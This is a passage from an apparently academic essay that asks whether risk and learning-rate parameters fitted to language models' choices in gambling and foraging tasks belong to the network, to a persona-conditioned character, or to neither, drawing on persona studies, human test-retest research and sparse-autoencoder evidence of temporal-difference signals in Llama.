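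Fading of this kind would blur a θ fitted to a whole game. Okada and colleagues may have prevented this by repeating the persona at the start of every call, but that meant giving the instruction 120 times.

### Character or obedience

The most obvious objection to these experiments is that a persona that states an attitude to risk also tells the model how to choose. If the prompt says that the player leans towards the bolder option and the player then does so, the fitted θ may show only that the model follows instructions.

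In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), GPT-4.1 played a slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor gambler and could stop at any time. The rich gambler played an average of 1.1 rounds and the poor one 37.4, and at least half of the poor gambler's sessions reached the 50-round limit. Dubedy compares this with prospect theory, in which people who feel they are losing take more risks. But the rich gambler's instructions were to preserve wealth and "avoid unnecessary risk", while the poor gambler's were to take calculated risks. Leaving at once is a good way to avoid unnecessary risk on a machine that breaks even or loses money on average.

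Dubedy replies that the poor gambler's behaviour goes beyond its prompt, which asks neither for such long sessions nor for a strategy that the model itself labelled risk-seeking in 85% of rounds. That is true, but any instruction leaves details for the model to fill in. The gamblers also started with different amounts of money ($10,000, $500 and $50), so changing the persona also changed the game. A better experiment would swap the goals of the rich and poor gamblers. If wealth still affected how long they played, the description of the person would be contributing something that the instruction did not.

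Two of Llama's bold personas allow a similar comparison, though not by design. Both end with the intention to lean towards the bolder option, but one considers risk-taking worthwhile in general, while the other considers only moderate risks worthwhile. Their values of θ are 1.40 and 1.43, with overlapping intervals. The shared intention seems to have determined θ, and the difference in attitude had no detectable effect, although the ceiling at 1.5 may have hidden a small one.

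Obedience doesn't explain all of the results, however. The average-payoff persona contains a clear instruction, which the agents failed to carry out. Under each of the six personas with varied choices, the agents went further out when they faced the less dangerous predator, so they were combining the persona with what the history showed, not just choosing a number to fit the persona.

GPT-4 showed the reverse in 2024. Ross and colleagues told it to be risk averse or loss averse, or not to be, and found no reliable change. For losses, one of these instructions shifted the fitted curve in the wrong direction. A single worked example of a risk-averse or loss-averse choice had more effect than the instruction. Playing a teenager changed GPT-4's loss aversion, even though the persona didn't mention loss aversion. This suggests that personas don't work only as indirect instructions, since a direct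 instruction should then have worked at least as well. Alternatively, GPT-4 may not have known how to turn an economist's term into a series of accepted and rejected amounts, which later models may do more easily.

Personas that never mention risk are a better test, and their effects are smaller and less regular. In Llama, θ ranged from 0.07 to 0.92 across the Big Five personas. It rose with the intended level of risk tolerance but never reached risk-seeking. Direct descriptions of risk tolerance moved it between 0 and 1.35. The values that only the direct descriptions reached may come from the model obeying the prompt. The rest could come from a simulated character, since a network that has learned how certain people behave should infer some of their caution from their other traits. They could also come from looser associations between words such as "careless" and large bets, which need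 not involve a character.

A defender of the simulator view should want to test several parameters at once. An experimenter could write short biographies that don't mention risk or learning and, before any model plays, ask readers to predict who would be bolder and who would change course sooner after a loss. If θ and α both matched the readers' predictions for several biographies of the same sort of person, obedience to instructions could not explain the result, because the biographies would contain no instructions about risk or learning. The game would also need locations that can't simply be ranked from safe to bold, so that a character's preferences and a keyword in the prompt could lead to different choices.

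## Fitted parameters when the prompt or framing changes

An experimenter can change a prompt a great deal without assigning the model a persona, for example by adding information to the list of past results, attributing earlier choices to another player, or labeling the machines with different letters. If a fitted parameter belongs to the default assistant, it should stay mostly the same under these changes, because they don't alter the assistant. The dispositional form of the network view allows for the parameter to change, provided it does so in a regular way.

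### One's own results and someone else's

Schubert and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Claude 1.3, a model now several generations old. In their basic casino task, the learning rate was 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. Taken literally, these numbers describe a badly deluded gambler. Suppose the gambler keeps playing a machine that pays half the time, and count a win as 1. The estimate V settles where the average push from wins equals the average push from losses:

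0.5 × α⁺ × (1 − V) = 0.5 × α⁻ × V

This gives V = α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻), or about 0.90. The same reasoning gives an average estimate of 0.74 for a machine that pays a quarter of the time. Claude's play still improved over the game, and the average reward it missed by not choosing the better machine fell from $0.09 to $0.05 per visit.

In the second task, Claude won or lost one point on each casino visit, and in half of the blocks the list also gave the result of the machine it had rejected ("On Machine E you would have earned -1.0 point"). Schubert and colleagues fitted separate learning rates for good and bad surprises on the chosen and rejected machines. Claude again learned more from good surprises on the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from bad surprises on the one it had rejected. Both tendencies favour the choice already made. A simpler version of the equations, with one rate for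 outcomes that confirm the choice and one for outcomes that contradict it, fitted better than the version with four rates (average probability 0.92).

The third task mixed 40 free choices with 40 results from another player, given in lines such as "someone else played Machine H". Claude's rates were 0.35 and 0.08 for its own choices. One rate fitted better than two for the other player's results, with an average probability of 0.77. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry disappears when the model isn't the one acting.

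That conclusion is a little strong. The BIC penalizes every extra parameter, which favors the version with one rate. If each run counts as 240 free choices and a second rate never improves the fit, the penalty alone gives the simpler version a probability of about 0.94. Chance improvements in fit would lower the average to roughly 0.89, which is still above 0.77, so the asymmetry may have shrunk but not disappeared.

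The framing changed who acted but not the model's identity. Claude's own results and the other player's appeared in the same list, so the difference in learning rates can't come from a switch between two characters or two conversations. A simulated optimistic gambler might learn differently from its own results than from someone else's, but so might a network that gives different weight to lines containing "you".

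The two kinds of line differed in other ways. The other player tried both machines equally often, while Claude mostly played the one it preferred. Only Claude's own results counted towards its total, and its lines used "earned" where the other player's used "received". A cleaner experiment would present one finished game in two versions, one with "you" and the other with "someone else", and compare Claude's next choice in each.

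The learning rate for good surprises also fell from 0.87 in the first task to 0.35 in the third, although both values concern Claude's own choices and neither prompt had a persona. The odds, payoffs and number of casinos had changed between the two tasks. The lopsidedness therefore persisted, but its size changed.

### The same patterns without text

Schubert and colleagues then ran the control that matters most for the simulator view. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, only to play the three games. At each step the network received its last choice, the payout and a few numbers about the situation, such as which casino it was in. Each of the 5,000 training episodes used new, random odds, and training adjusted the weights to increase total winnings. The researchers then froze the weights, had the networks play the same tasks as Claude, and fitted the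 same equations.

All three patterns reappeared. The networks learned more from good surprises on the machine they had chosen and more from bad surprises on the one they had rejected, and the asymmetry for the rejected machine was even stronger than Claude's. For results they had not chosen, one learning rate again fitted better than two (average probability 0.85). The networks also played better than both Claude and people.

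These networks had read no text and had no characters to play, so a network can produce the patterns without simulating a character. The fact that Claude learns unevenly, as people do, therefore doesn't show that it is simulating a person who learns that way. Claude may still produce the patterns differently from the small networks, because they learned by playing for reward and Claude learned mostly from text, including many stories about gamblers and perhaps psychology papers on optimism bias.

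An experiment in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) examines that second route. In 800 sessions, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B received made-up results from a large or small sample of human participants, who were either loss averse or gain seeking. The experiment tested whether the models would copy the bias. A transformer trained only on bandits could not copy people in this way, because nobody can tell it what people do. An experimenter could adapt the design to learning rates by telling a language model that people learn more from bad news and then fitting α⁺ and α⁻ again.

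In the third task, the small networks used as a control received a two-digit code with each result, 00 for a free choice and 10 or 01 for a forced one. The researchers in effect labeled which results were the network's own. This label for agency didn't require the network to have a self, and the words "you" and "someone else" could be working as the same kind of label for Claude.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that uneven learning is rational in these games, since networks trained to win them end up with it. The fitted rates may then reflect the games as much as the player. A game in which overweighting good news loses money would help separate the two, but the researchers leave open what a language model would do in one. Transformers trained on such a game should not show the asymmetry. If a language model still did, the asymmetry would seem to come from the model rather than the game,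 though this wouldn't settle whether it comes from a character's optimism or from the network.

### A lopsided fit without a lopsided learner

The asymmetry might also come from the equations. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, fitted separate learning rates to a simulated player who has no bias at all. This player follows Bayesian statistics, the standard mathematics of updating on evidence, and estimates a machine's chance of paying as (wins + 1) / (results + 2). In the form of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this amounts to

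α = 1 / (n + 3)

where n is the number of results already seen from that machine. The first result moves the estimate a third of the way, and the twenty-first moves it by 1/23. Wins and losses get the same rate. The fit nevertheless reported that the player learned more from good news about the chosen machine and more from bad news about the rejected one.

Godara traces this to how often the player switches. As the learning rate falls, each outcome changes the player's estimates less, and the player switches machines less often. Equations with one constant rate can't reproduce this because their estimates keep fluctuating. Equations with two rates can reduce switching by making losses on the favoured machine count for less, which appears as a bias in the fit.

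Godara discusses experiments on people, not language models, but the argument applies quite directly to the small transformers because networks trained in this way come close to ideal Bayesian play, as Schubert and colleagues themselves point out. The argument would probably explain the third pattern too. The other player tried both machines equally often, so extra learning from good news would raise both estimates alike and do little to keep anyone on one machine. Separate learning rates for good and bad news would therefore not improve the fit.

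If this is what happened with Claude, the values 0.87 and 0.10 result from fitting equations with constant rates to a player whose rate falls, and they describe neither a network nor a character that favours good news. It is unclear whether a falling rate can produce values that far apart, but simulating Bayesian players in Claude's exact task would be an easy way to find out.

Godara also proposes a test in which the player gets a new machine at the end of the game. For a language model, the prompt could state the new machine's odds. Suppose the old machine pays half the time and the new one 70% of the time. A player with rates of 0.87 and 0.10 values the old machine at about 0.90 and should stay with it, while an unbiased player values it at about 0.50 and should move. The test probes the player's estimates themselves, which an ordinary game doesn't reveal.

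A tendency to repeat earlier choices can produce the same false bias, as Katahira showed in 2018, and more recent language models have something like this tendency. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then let it answer again, often after advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt displayed its first answer and 32.5% of the time when "xx" replaced it. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answer more often when the prompt displayed it.

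When its first answer was hidden, however, Gemma gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with it. Such advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it would move an ideal Bayesian's, while advice that agreed moved it 1.10 times as far. Gemma therefore overweighted opposing advice even though it also tended to keep an answer it could see. This isn't a failed replication of the casino results, because Kumaran and colleagues tested advice rather than payouts and fitted no learning rates. It does suggest that the equations should include a separate term for repetition. Without one, a model that is only repeating its earlier choices may appear to ignore bad outcomes.

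### Comparisons that add no information

A 2024 study by Hayes and colleagues varied only the list of results in the prompt. The standard prompt listed payouts neutrally, while the comparisons prompt also stated how the payouts in each round compared. The study gave five bandit tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral, all now old models, with 30 runs for each combination of task, model and prompt. During training, the slot machines appeared in fixed groups of two or three, and the list showed what every machine in the group had paid. In the transfer test that followed, the model chose between machines from different groups and received no more results.

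In one task, a machine paying about $18 was always paired with one paying about $15, and a machine paying about $27 with one paying about $30. When the $18 and $27 machines meet in the transfer test, the right choice is obvious from the payouts. But the $18 machine had nearly always beaten its partner, and the $27 machine had nearly always lost. The equations represent the pull of these past comparisons with a parameter ω:

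value = (1 − ω) × absolute payout + ω × relative payout

Both payouts run from 0 to 1. The absolute payout measures where a result falls in the range of all payouts seen so far, and the relative payout measures where it falls within the current round.

Hayes and colleagues compared eight sets of equations. Each set used either a purely absolute value (ω = 0) or a mixture, one or two learning rates, and either one inverse temperature throughout or a separate one for the transfer test. Which set fit best depended on the task, the prompt and the language model, though mixtures fit best more often in every task but one, and sets with two learning rates fit best more often than sets with one. To compare parameters, the researchers always used the set with the most parameters.

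| Average over tasks and models | Standard prompt | Comparisons prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Relative encoding (ω) | 0.131 | 0.264 |
| Learning rate, confirming outcomes | 0.483 | 0.505 |
| Learning rate, contradicting outcomes | 0.166 | 0.182 |
| Best choices in training | 74.6% | 81.5% |
| Best choices in the transfer test | 77.1% | 73.4% |

The change in ω is large enough to affect choices. With ω at 0.131, the $18 machine has a value of about 0.26 and the $27 machine about 0.50. With ω at 0.264, the values are about 0.37 and 0.42. At the average inverse temperature from the transfer test, the chance of picking the better machine falls from about 94% to 64%. The parameter values are averages across tasks applied to a single pair of machines, so this calculation only illustrates the size of the effect.

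The rewording that doubled ω hardly changed the two learning rates, which shows that parameters from the same fit can differ in how much they depend on the prompt. But Godara argues that the equations tend to separate the two learning rates for any player whose choices become stable. That may be why the rates stayed apart under both prompts, which complicates the comparison with ω.

ω does not look like a trait of the default assistant. The comparisons prompt did not mention the assistant, and the four language models had similar values of ω on average. The prompt also strongly affected gemma-7b, a base model with no assistant training. In the transfer test, gemma-7b chose machines with the better relative record 61% of the time under the standard prompt and 91% under the comparisons prompt. An ideal player would do so 62.5% of the time. In earlier work by the same researchers, asking models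 to estimate expected payoffs before choosing nearly eliminated the bias. These results fit a network that relies on whatever information the prompt makes easy to use.

Two other parameters are even harder to attribute to a character. One measures a preference for the machine named first in the prompt. It averaged 1.176, and at that value a model would pick the first of two equally good machines about 76% of the time. The other is β, which averaged 20.2 in training and 11.3 in the transfer test. Hayes and colleagues say this drop may be interpreted as a kind of forgetting, but the full list of results was still in the prompt during the transfer test. Unfamiliar pairs may simply have been harder for the models to compare.

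### Evidence from newer models

More recent studies address these patterns only indirectly. Wang and colleagues fitted a single learning rate to each of their three models, so their results can't show whether newer models learn unevenly. The models almost always chose Planet X on the first trip, before they had seen any results. Their later tendency to stick with a choice may therefore have started as a preference for the letter X or for its position in the prompt.

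*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) gave models the history of the game either in full or as a running chat. Models learned slightly better with the full history, but not consistently. On average, their choices matched those of a player who goes by recent results in 78% to 91% of decisions. Such a player has a high learning rate in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, whereas Wang and colleagues found low ones. The two studies used different models and games, so their results don't conflict, but they give little support to the idea that language models have a typical learning rate across games.

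A parameter that stays constant when the framing changes can also be evidence against a simulated character. The best-known framing experiments describe the same outcomes as either gains or losses, and people usually take more risks when they read about losses. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), language models took such tests as "digital twins" of human participants. The DeepSeek models were about equally risk-averse in both versions. Twins that had taken on the participants' habits should have shifted with the framing, as the participants did. These results are choices, not fitted parameters, but a model fitted to them would give a stable risk aversion that doesn't match the people the twins were meant to imitate.

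### Measuring sensitivity to wording

Most of these studies compare two or three prompts, which can show that wording matters but not how much it matters relative to the thing being measured. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measure both in *The Unsampled Truth*. They wrote each of five personas in five ways and used five versions of the task instruction, five of the questionnaire item and five sets of answer symbols, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. All combinations give 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts per model and item. Only the choice of persona should affect the answer, so the researchers count the influence of the other four components, including the persona's wording, as artefact.

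For every pair of prompts, they calculated a distance d between the model's two distributions of answers. With N prompts, the total variation is

SS = (1/N) × [sum of d² over all pairs]

To find the share that belongs to one component, such as the answer symbols, they repeated the calculation within each group of prompts that use the same symbols, added up the groups, and calculated

share = (SS − SS within groups) / SS

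The artefact share is then the sum of the four artefact components' shares, divided by that sum plus the persona's share.

In 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, the artefact share exceeded 50% for many items on a Big Five questionnaire and was typically above 80% on a questionnaire about darker traits. Changing the task instructions or answer symbols usually had more influence than rephrasing the persona or the item. The models are small and answered with a single token, and the personas may contain too little information about the traits, as Schwager and colleagues acknowledge. The artefact share also combines four artefacts, so it can exceed 50% even when the persona matters more than any one of them. If the persona explained 20% of the variation and each artefact 6%, for example, the artefact share would be 55%.

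The method is simpler when applied to θ. The distance between two prompts is the difference between their fitted values, and SS is the ordinary sum of squared deviations from the mean. The main obstacle is the number of model calls. Running Okada and colleagues' 120-round foraging game once under each of 3,125 prompts would take 375,000 calls. Using three versions of each component would require only 243 prompts. Ten runs of each would take about 290,000 calls and would separate the effect of wording from noise in the fit. If changing the machine-readable format of the reply moved θ as far as changing the persona did, nobody could call the 1.40 a property of a bold forager.

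### Telling the views apart

All three views can explain why a fitted parameter stays constant when the prompt changes. If the parameter describes the network, the function f(p) may be flat in the direction of that change. If it describes a simulated character, the default assistant hasn't changed. If it describes neither and only summarizes choices, similar choices get similar summaries. The three views can explain a shift almost as easily. On the first, the network responds to its input. On the second, the assistant reacts to new circumstances as a person would. On the third, a new prompt makes a new conversation with its own parameters.

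The views differ on which changes matter. The letter on a slot machine is irrelevant to how bold anyone is, so if θ depended on it, θ would be hard to attribute to a character. The network view could still hold if the effect were regular, like the preference for the first machine named. If the effect changed direction from task to task, the summary version would be the safest choice.

The casino task with two players could provide a more direct test. The prompt would tell the model that it is Anna, and the list would give results for Anna and Ben by name, without using "you". If the simulator view is right, learning should be lopsided for Anna's results and more even for Ben's, and the pattern should swap when the model is told it is Ben. In a second version, the list would be Ben's own notes, copied from a friend's letter to him, so that "you" always means Ben while the model is still Anna.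 If learning were now lopsided for Ben's results, the network would be responding to the word "you". If it were still lopsided for Anna's, the simulator view would gain support that experiments without an assigned persona cannot provide. That conclusion would require that both players had tried the machines equally often and that the equations allowed for a falling learning rate.

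## The same question in people

Psychologists can check on people whether a change in Llama's θ under a persona shows that θ belongs to the character the persona describes. A person has one brain whatever role they take on, so if people's fitted parameters also change with a role or a task, such a change alone can't show that a parameter belongs to a character.

### Thinking like a trader

The closest human experiment concerns loss aversion, the parameter λ by which prospect theory multiplies losses. In *Thinking like a trader selectively reduces individuals' loss aversion*, Sokol-Hessner and colleagues (2009) tested whether people can change this parameter on purpose. Volunteers made risky choices about money, and for some choices they viewed the gambles as a trader would. The researchers fitted an economic model to the choices and found that λ was lower when people thought like traders.

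A modest change in λ can reverse a decision. A player is offered a coin flip that wins $10 or loses $6. If we ignore any curvature in how people value money, she declines with a λ of 2, because the loss counts as 12, and accepts with a λ of 1.5, because it counts as 9.

Measurements of the volunteers' bodies make it less likely that they only worked out what a trader would choose, as an actor can play a miser without becoming stingy. NYU's *Thinking Like A Trader* (2019), an abstract for a talk about a series of these studies, reports that the strategy also weakened people's emotional responses to losses and the brain responses that accompany loss aversion. This isn't conclusive, since an actor's heart can race on stage too, but the weaker responses occurred in the volunteers themselves rather than in the imaginary trader.

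*Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals* tested a similar strategy in an investment game, where it had a more limited effect. People invested 45% on average when using it and 42% otherwise. The strategy had more effect on how they reacted to missed gains. Normally, a rising market made people increase their next bet most if their last bet had been small. With the strategy, the coefficient for this pattern went from −2.96 to −0.69, which is not distinguishable from zero. As the title indicates, the strategy did not change the signals for reward prediction errors, which a learning rate multiplies. An instruction can therefore change one part of how a person decides without changing another.

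Asking people to choose as someone else is closer to giving a model a persona. In *Standing in Your Peer's Shoes Hurts Your Feats*, people who made ten choices from their own perspective took the risky option a median of seven times. A second group, choosing from a peer's perspective, took it a median of five times. Earlier research had found a difference in the opposite direction, so the effect may depend on the method. The second group's choices are evidence of how they imagine their peers, and it would be odd to report them as the group's own attitude to risk.

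An instruction can change a person's own attitude, or it can lead her to act out an attitude she attributes to somebody else. Either would change a parameter fitted to her choices, so the choices alone may not show which happened. With people, researchers can also look for bodily signs of the difference or ask them afterwards.

### The same people in three tasks

Fitted parameters also change when nobody is playing a role. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. In the butterfly task, players learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was correct 70% of the time. In the coin task, one of two boxes paid out on 75% of tries and the other never did, and the boxes switched without warning. In the button task,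 players learned which of three buttons went with each picture, from feedback that was always correct.

The average learning rate for good outcomes, α⁺, was 0.22 in the butterfly task, 0.77 in the coin task and 0.07 in the button task. The averages varied far more between tasks than individual rates did within each task, where the standard deviations were between 0.09 and 0.18. Some of the gap comes from the equations, because those for the button task had a separate component for working memory, so the 0.07 describes only the learning that this component doesn't account for.

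People could still have ranked in the same order across tasks, with the fastest learners in one also the fastest in the next. To test this, Eckstein and colleagues predicted each person's parameter in one task from the same parameter in another, controlling for age. A coefficient of 0.28 means that someone one standard deviation above average in one task is predicted to be 0.28 standard deviations above average in the other.

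| Parameter | Butterfly and coin | Butterfly and button | Coin and button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice noise | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Learning rate, good outcomes | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Learning rate, bad outcomes | no comparison | no comparison | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Forgetting | no comparison | 0.10 (not significant) | no comparison |

People partly kept their rank order in choice noise (roughly the inverse of β) and α⁺, but only between tasks with more in common. The abstract lists learning rates among the parameters that did not generalize, without this qualification. To rule out a weakness in the method, the researchers simulated players with the same parameters in all three tasks. The fits to those players showed a clear relationship between tasks for every parameter, and most of the human correlations were significantly weaker.

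A person might have no fixed learning rate for bad outcomes, α⁻, because the best rate depends on the task. In the button task, a bad outcome always meant a wrong answer, and people who learned quickly from bad outcomes did better. In the coin task, the right box often paid nothing, and people who learned quickly from bad outcomes did worse. If a good player uses a high α⁻ in the button task and a low one in the coin task, that adjustment is part of her skill as a learner, and we have no reason to assume a second learner for the second task.

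Eckstein and colleagues draw a more sceptical conclusion. They say that researchers cannot measure a person's "intrinsic learning rate", the kind of quantity that Okada and colleagues hoped to isolate in Llama. They also doubt that the parameter measures one process. The coin task's α⁺ did not help to predict α⁺ in the butterfly task, but every other parameter from the coin task did, as did working-memory capacity in the button task. Yet in both the butterfly and coin tasks, α⁺ was related to repeating a choice after a win. α⁺ could therefore describe choices consistently even if different mental processes produce them. This is close to the summary version of the view that parameters describe neither network nor character, though here it applies to people, who certainly have minds.

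### The same people two weeks later

Parameters are steadier when the same person repeats the same task. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) gave 548 people five tasks, and 115 of them repeated the tasks after 14 days. The average test-retest reliability was 0.426 when the researchers estimated the parameters separately for each session, and 0.635 when they used a single model to estimate both sessions' parameters and the correlation between them. Three of the four parameters in one task had a reliability of zero with both methods.

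Across tasks, most parameters that should have measured similar things were unrelated. Only those resembling β were related, and even the strongest relationship was only 0.345 in a joint estimate. Only two tasks had a learning rate, and one of them was the task with the unreliable parameters, so the comparison is a poor test of whether learning rates carry over from one task to another.

In other studies, the retest reliability of learning rates ranges from poor to excellent. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* reports reliabilities of 0.60 for rewards and 0.63 for punishments in a four-armed bandit task. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* reports 0.53 for losses but only 0.23 for wins.

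A longer study, *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (Schurr, Reznik and colleagues, 2024), tried to find out why the numbers change. Ninety people did seven tasks every week for twelve weeks and reported their moods. In a task where players learn when to press a key and when to hold back, reliability was 0.9 for the learning rate but only 0.45 for the rate of random responses. The researchers then split each parameter's change over time into the parts due to practice, mood and random noise. The weight that people gave to rewards and punishments rose with practice, which accounted for about half of its change. Its reliability was still 0.99, because people differed so much that a shared rise barely changed their ranking.

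Those high values depend on a hierarchical fit, which tied each person's weekly estimates to that person's own average. When Schurr and colleagues removed this tie, reliability fell for every parameter, and most ended up in the range they call poor. Still, when they applied the hierarchical fit to simulated people whose parameters never changed, reliability was nearly perfect. The lower values for real people under the same fit therefore suggest that their parameters do change from week to week.

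### Trait, situation and noise

Personality psychologists have a standard way to describe someone who is both consistent and changeable. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, write it as

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where Y is the behaviour, τ the person's stable level, s(X) the response to the situation X, and ε noise. If Y is a fitted λ, the trader instruction belongs to X. A volunteer's λ can fall in that situation while τ stays the same, and both τ and her way of responding to situations are facts about her. A parameter can thus vary without changing its bearer.

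People also differ in how they respond to situations, which the simple formula leaves out. Harry and Feng imagine a resident who ignores a flood warning texted by the city but leaves at once when a neighbour knocks. "Distrusts authorities" describes part of this, but another resident who distrusts authorities might ignore the neighbour too. Such differences are an interaction between person and situation. The human retests are some evidence of something similar, since people's results match their earlier results on the same task much more closely than their results on a different task.

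Harry and Feng use the split to criticize simulated populations, in which a language model plays many people from written profiles. They prove that a fixed persona cannot reproduce a real person's individual pattern of responses if neither the persona nor the choice of situation carries information about that pattern beyond the person's general type. The result depends heavily on this condition. A persona that mentioned the neighbour would violate it, and Harry and Feng acknowledge that profiles built from a person's own behaviour in different situations would too.

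They also compared simulated people with 1,667 Reddit users who had each posted in three different forums. Differences between people made up about 1% of the variation in the real users' personality scores, but 91% when Claude Haiku 4.5 played them from fixed personas. Mentioning the forum lowered this to 80%, and a version that chose a different identity for each forum lowered it to 29%, although it was no better at matching how each person changed between forums. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the real scores came from posts while the simulated people gave ratings, and in the *Stable Personas* study ratings were more stable than writing.

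In Harry and Feng's full formula, the simulated person has the stable traits, and the language model is the function that turns traits and situation into behaviour. This suits the simulator view, though they are writing about simulated populations and don't discuss what a fitted parameter such as a learning rate describes.

The same arithmetic works if the network is instead treated as the person and the persona as part of the situation. Then τ is the network's average level across personas, and an interaction means that a persona affects two networks differently, as when the openness personas raised one parameter in GPT-4o and lowered it in GPT-4-Turbo. The split can measure how much of the variation is associated with the persona and how much with the network, but a researcher has to decide beforehand which to treat as the person.

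### A self to return to

That decision is easy with human volunteers, because a volunteer stops thinking like a trader when the experiment ends and returns to her usual attitude to losses. She has the same body and bank account as before, and she remembers what happened. Memory also affects fitted parameters. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, people's sensitivity to rewards and punishments rose almost threefold between the first session and the third day, then levelled off.

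Llama can't carry practice over from one game to the next, and repeating a game after two weeks is the same as after two seconds. High retest reliability in people is evidence that something about them has lasted, whereas Llama's weights were already known to stay the same.

It is also unclear which of Llama's characters would count as its usual self. Harry and Feng allow a simulated person to have a baseline identity, which applies when a situation doesn't call up any other. They included one for the Reddit users but not in a second study, and think that whether to include one should be decided from the data. The default assistant could be Llama's baseline or just the character that an empty slot calls up.

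A defender of the simulator view can say that the comparison with people fails here. The volunteer takes on a role, and she is the same person before, during and after the change in her λ. On Shanahan and colleagues' account, no such individual is playing the bold forager. The default assistant appears more often than other characters, but that doesn't make the forager's choices the assistant's. The trader experiment then shows that a parameter can vary within one bearer when there is one, but whether a network has such a bearer is the question in dispute.

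The network view doesn't need to treat any one character as special. Its defender can answer that the weights provide the continuity, as the volunteer's brain does for her, and that her brain has no single λ either. The default assistant would then be only the network's response to one common kind of prompt.

The size of the changes does not clearly favour the simulator view. Excluding the two personas that never left the first location, a few words in the prompt moved Llama's average θ between 0.33 and 1.46, a range more than three times the standard deviation among people in the same foraging game. By comparison, the trader-like strategy in the investment game moved people's average investment by three percentage points. But learning rates also differed by several standard deviations across Eckstein and colleagues' tasks, and nobody took this to mean that each task had a different learner.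 Those tasks also differed in their rules and equations, which Llama's did not, so neither comparison is quite fair.

A more direct test for a usual self would be to remove the persona halfway through a game. Suppose Llama foraged for 60 rounds as the bold character, and the experimenter then deleted the persona from the prompt but kept the list of past choices. If θ soon fell to around 0.65, the network would have a state it returns to, as the volunteer does. If the boldness continued, the record of earlier choices would be enough to sustain the character. A base model would be a useful comparison because, on the simulator view, it should have no usual self to return to. Either outcome would be compatible with the network view, but a quick return in the chat model would make it harder to treat the default assistant as just another character.

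## What is found inside the network

Two networks can make the same choices by different computations, and a parameter fitted to those choices would be the same for both. Unlike the employer program in Sohail and colleagues' game, Llama has no learning rate written into its code, but its developers have published its weights, so researchers can record what the network computes while it plays and alter parts of the computation.

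Take the learning rate. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a player who starts with an estimate V₀ and sees n payouts from a machine ends up with

V = (1 − α)ⁿ × V₀ + α × [latest payout + (1 − α) × the one before + (1 − α)² × the one before that + …]

With a learning rate of α = 0.3, the latest payout has a weight of 0.30, the one before it 0.21 and the one before that 0.147. A player could arrive at this weighted average by keeping a running estimate and using the prediction error to correct it after each payout. It could also reread the whole list of payouts before every choice and calculate the average directly, without computing a prediction error. A language model gets the whole list with every call, so it could use either method, and its choices would be the same.

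### Three possible arrangements

If the network contains something that works as a learning mechanism, all its characters might share it, unchanged by persona. A bold forager and a nervous accountant would then learn equally fast, and the learning rate would describe the network. If the fitted learning rate, α, still changed with the persona, something other than learning speed would have to be the cause, such as the persona biasing choices after learning.

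Alternatively, the characters might share one mechanism whose settings the persona adjusts. The mechanism and the rule that turns a persona into a setting, which is the function f(p) from the network view, would then both be properties of the network. But a setting such as an α of 0.12 would exist only while the persona was in the prompt. A defender of the simulator view could reasonably attribute that value to the character and the mechanism to the network.

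The remaining possibility is that different characters use separate mechanisms, so disabling the one the bold forager uses to learn would leave the accountant's learning intact. This would be the strongest support for the simulator view, because the parameter would describe a mechanism that works only for one character. But separate mechanisms seem wasteful, since a network that can play thousands of characters would have to store much the same mechanism many times.

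If nothing inside the network behaved like a learning rate, the summary version would be right about α, no matter how well the equations predicted choices. Applying the three views this way goes beyond what researchers who have looked inside networks set out to test.

### Signals that resemble prediction errors

The most relevant study of learning, though now fairly old, is *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3 70B played a game in which it first chose left or right, which led to an apple or an orange and no points, and then chose left or right again for points. It played 30 rounds in each of 100 runs, with random moves in the first seven rounds.

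To learn which first move is better, a player has to pass value back from the second step. The temporal-difference rule does this with a broader kind of prediction error:

error = r + γ × (value of the best next option) − current estimate

The discount γ, 0.99 here, makes later rewards count slightly less. When no further step follows, the temporal-difference error is the same as the prediction error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. A model using the temporal-difference rule predicted Llama's choices better than one that used only immediate rewards. It also predicted them much better than a model that repeats past moves, which did worse than chance. That last comparison means little, because the repetition model could always have matched chance with β = 0 if β had been fitted freely.

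Llama stores 8,192 numbers, called activations, for each token, and 80 successive blocks of the network update them. Single activations are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that re-express the activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in block 34 correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. When the researchers set this feature to zero, Llama earned fewer points and played less like a temporal-difference learner. Llama's play did not become less like that learner's when they set to zero the feature in the same block that was least related to the error.

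The correlation of 0.58 between the feature and the error means they share only about a third of their variation, and the researchers chose the feature as the best match from many candidates. The effect of switching it off is stronger evidence, because switching off a chance match would probably have had no such effect.

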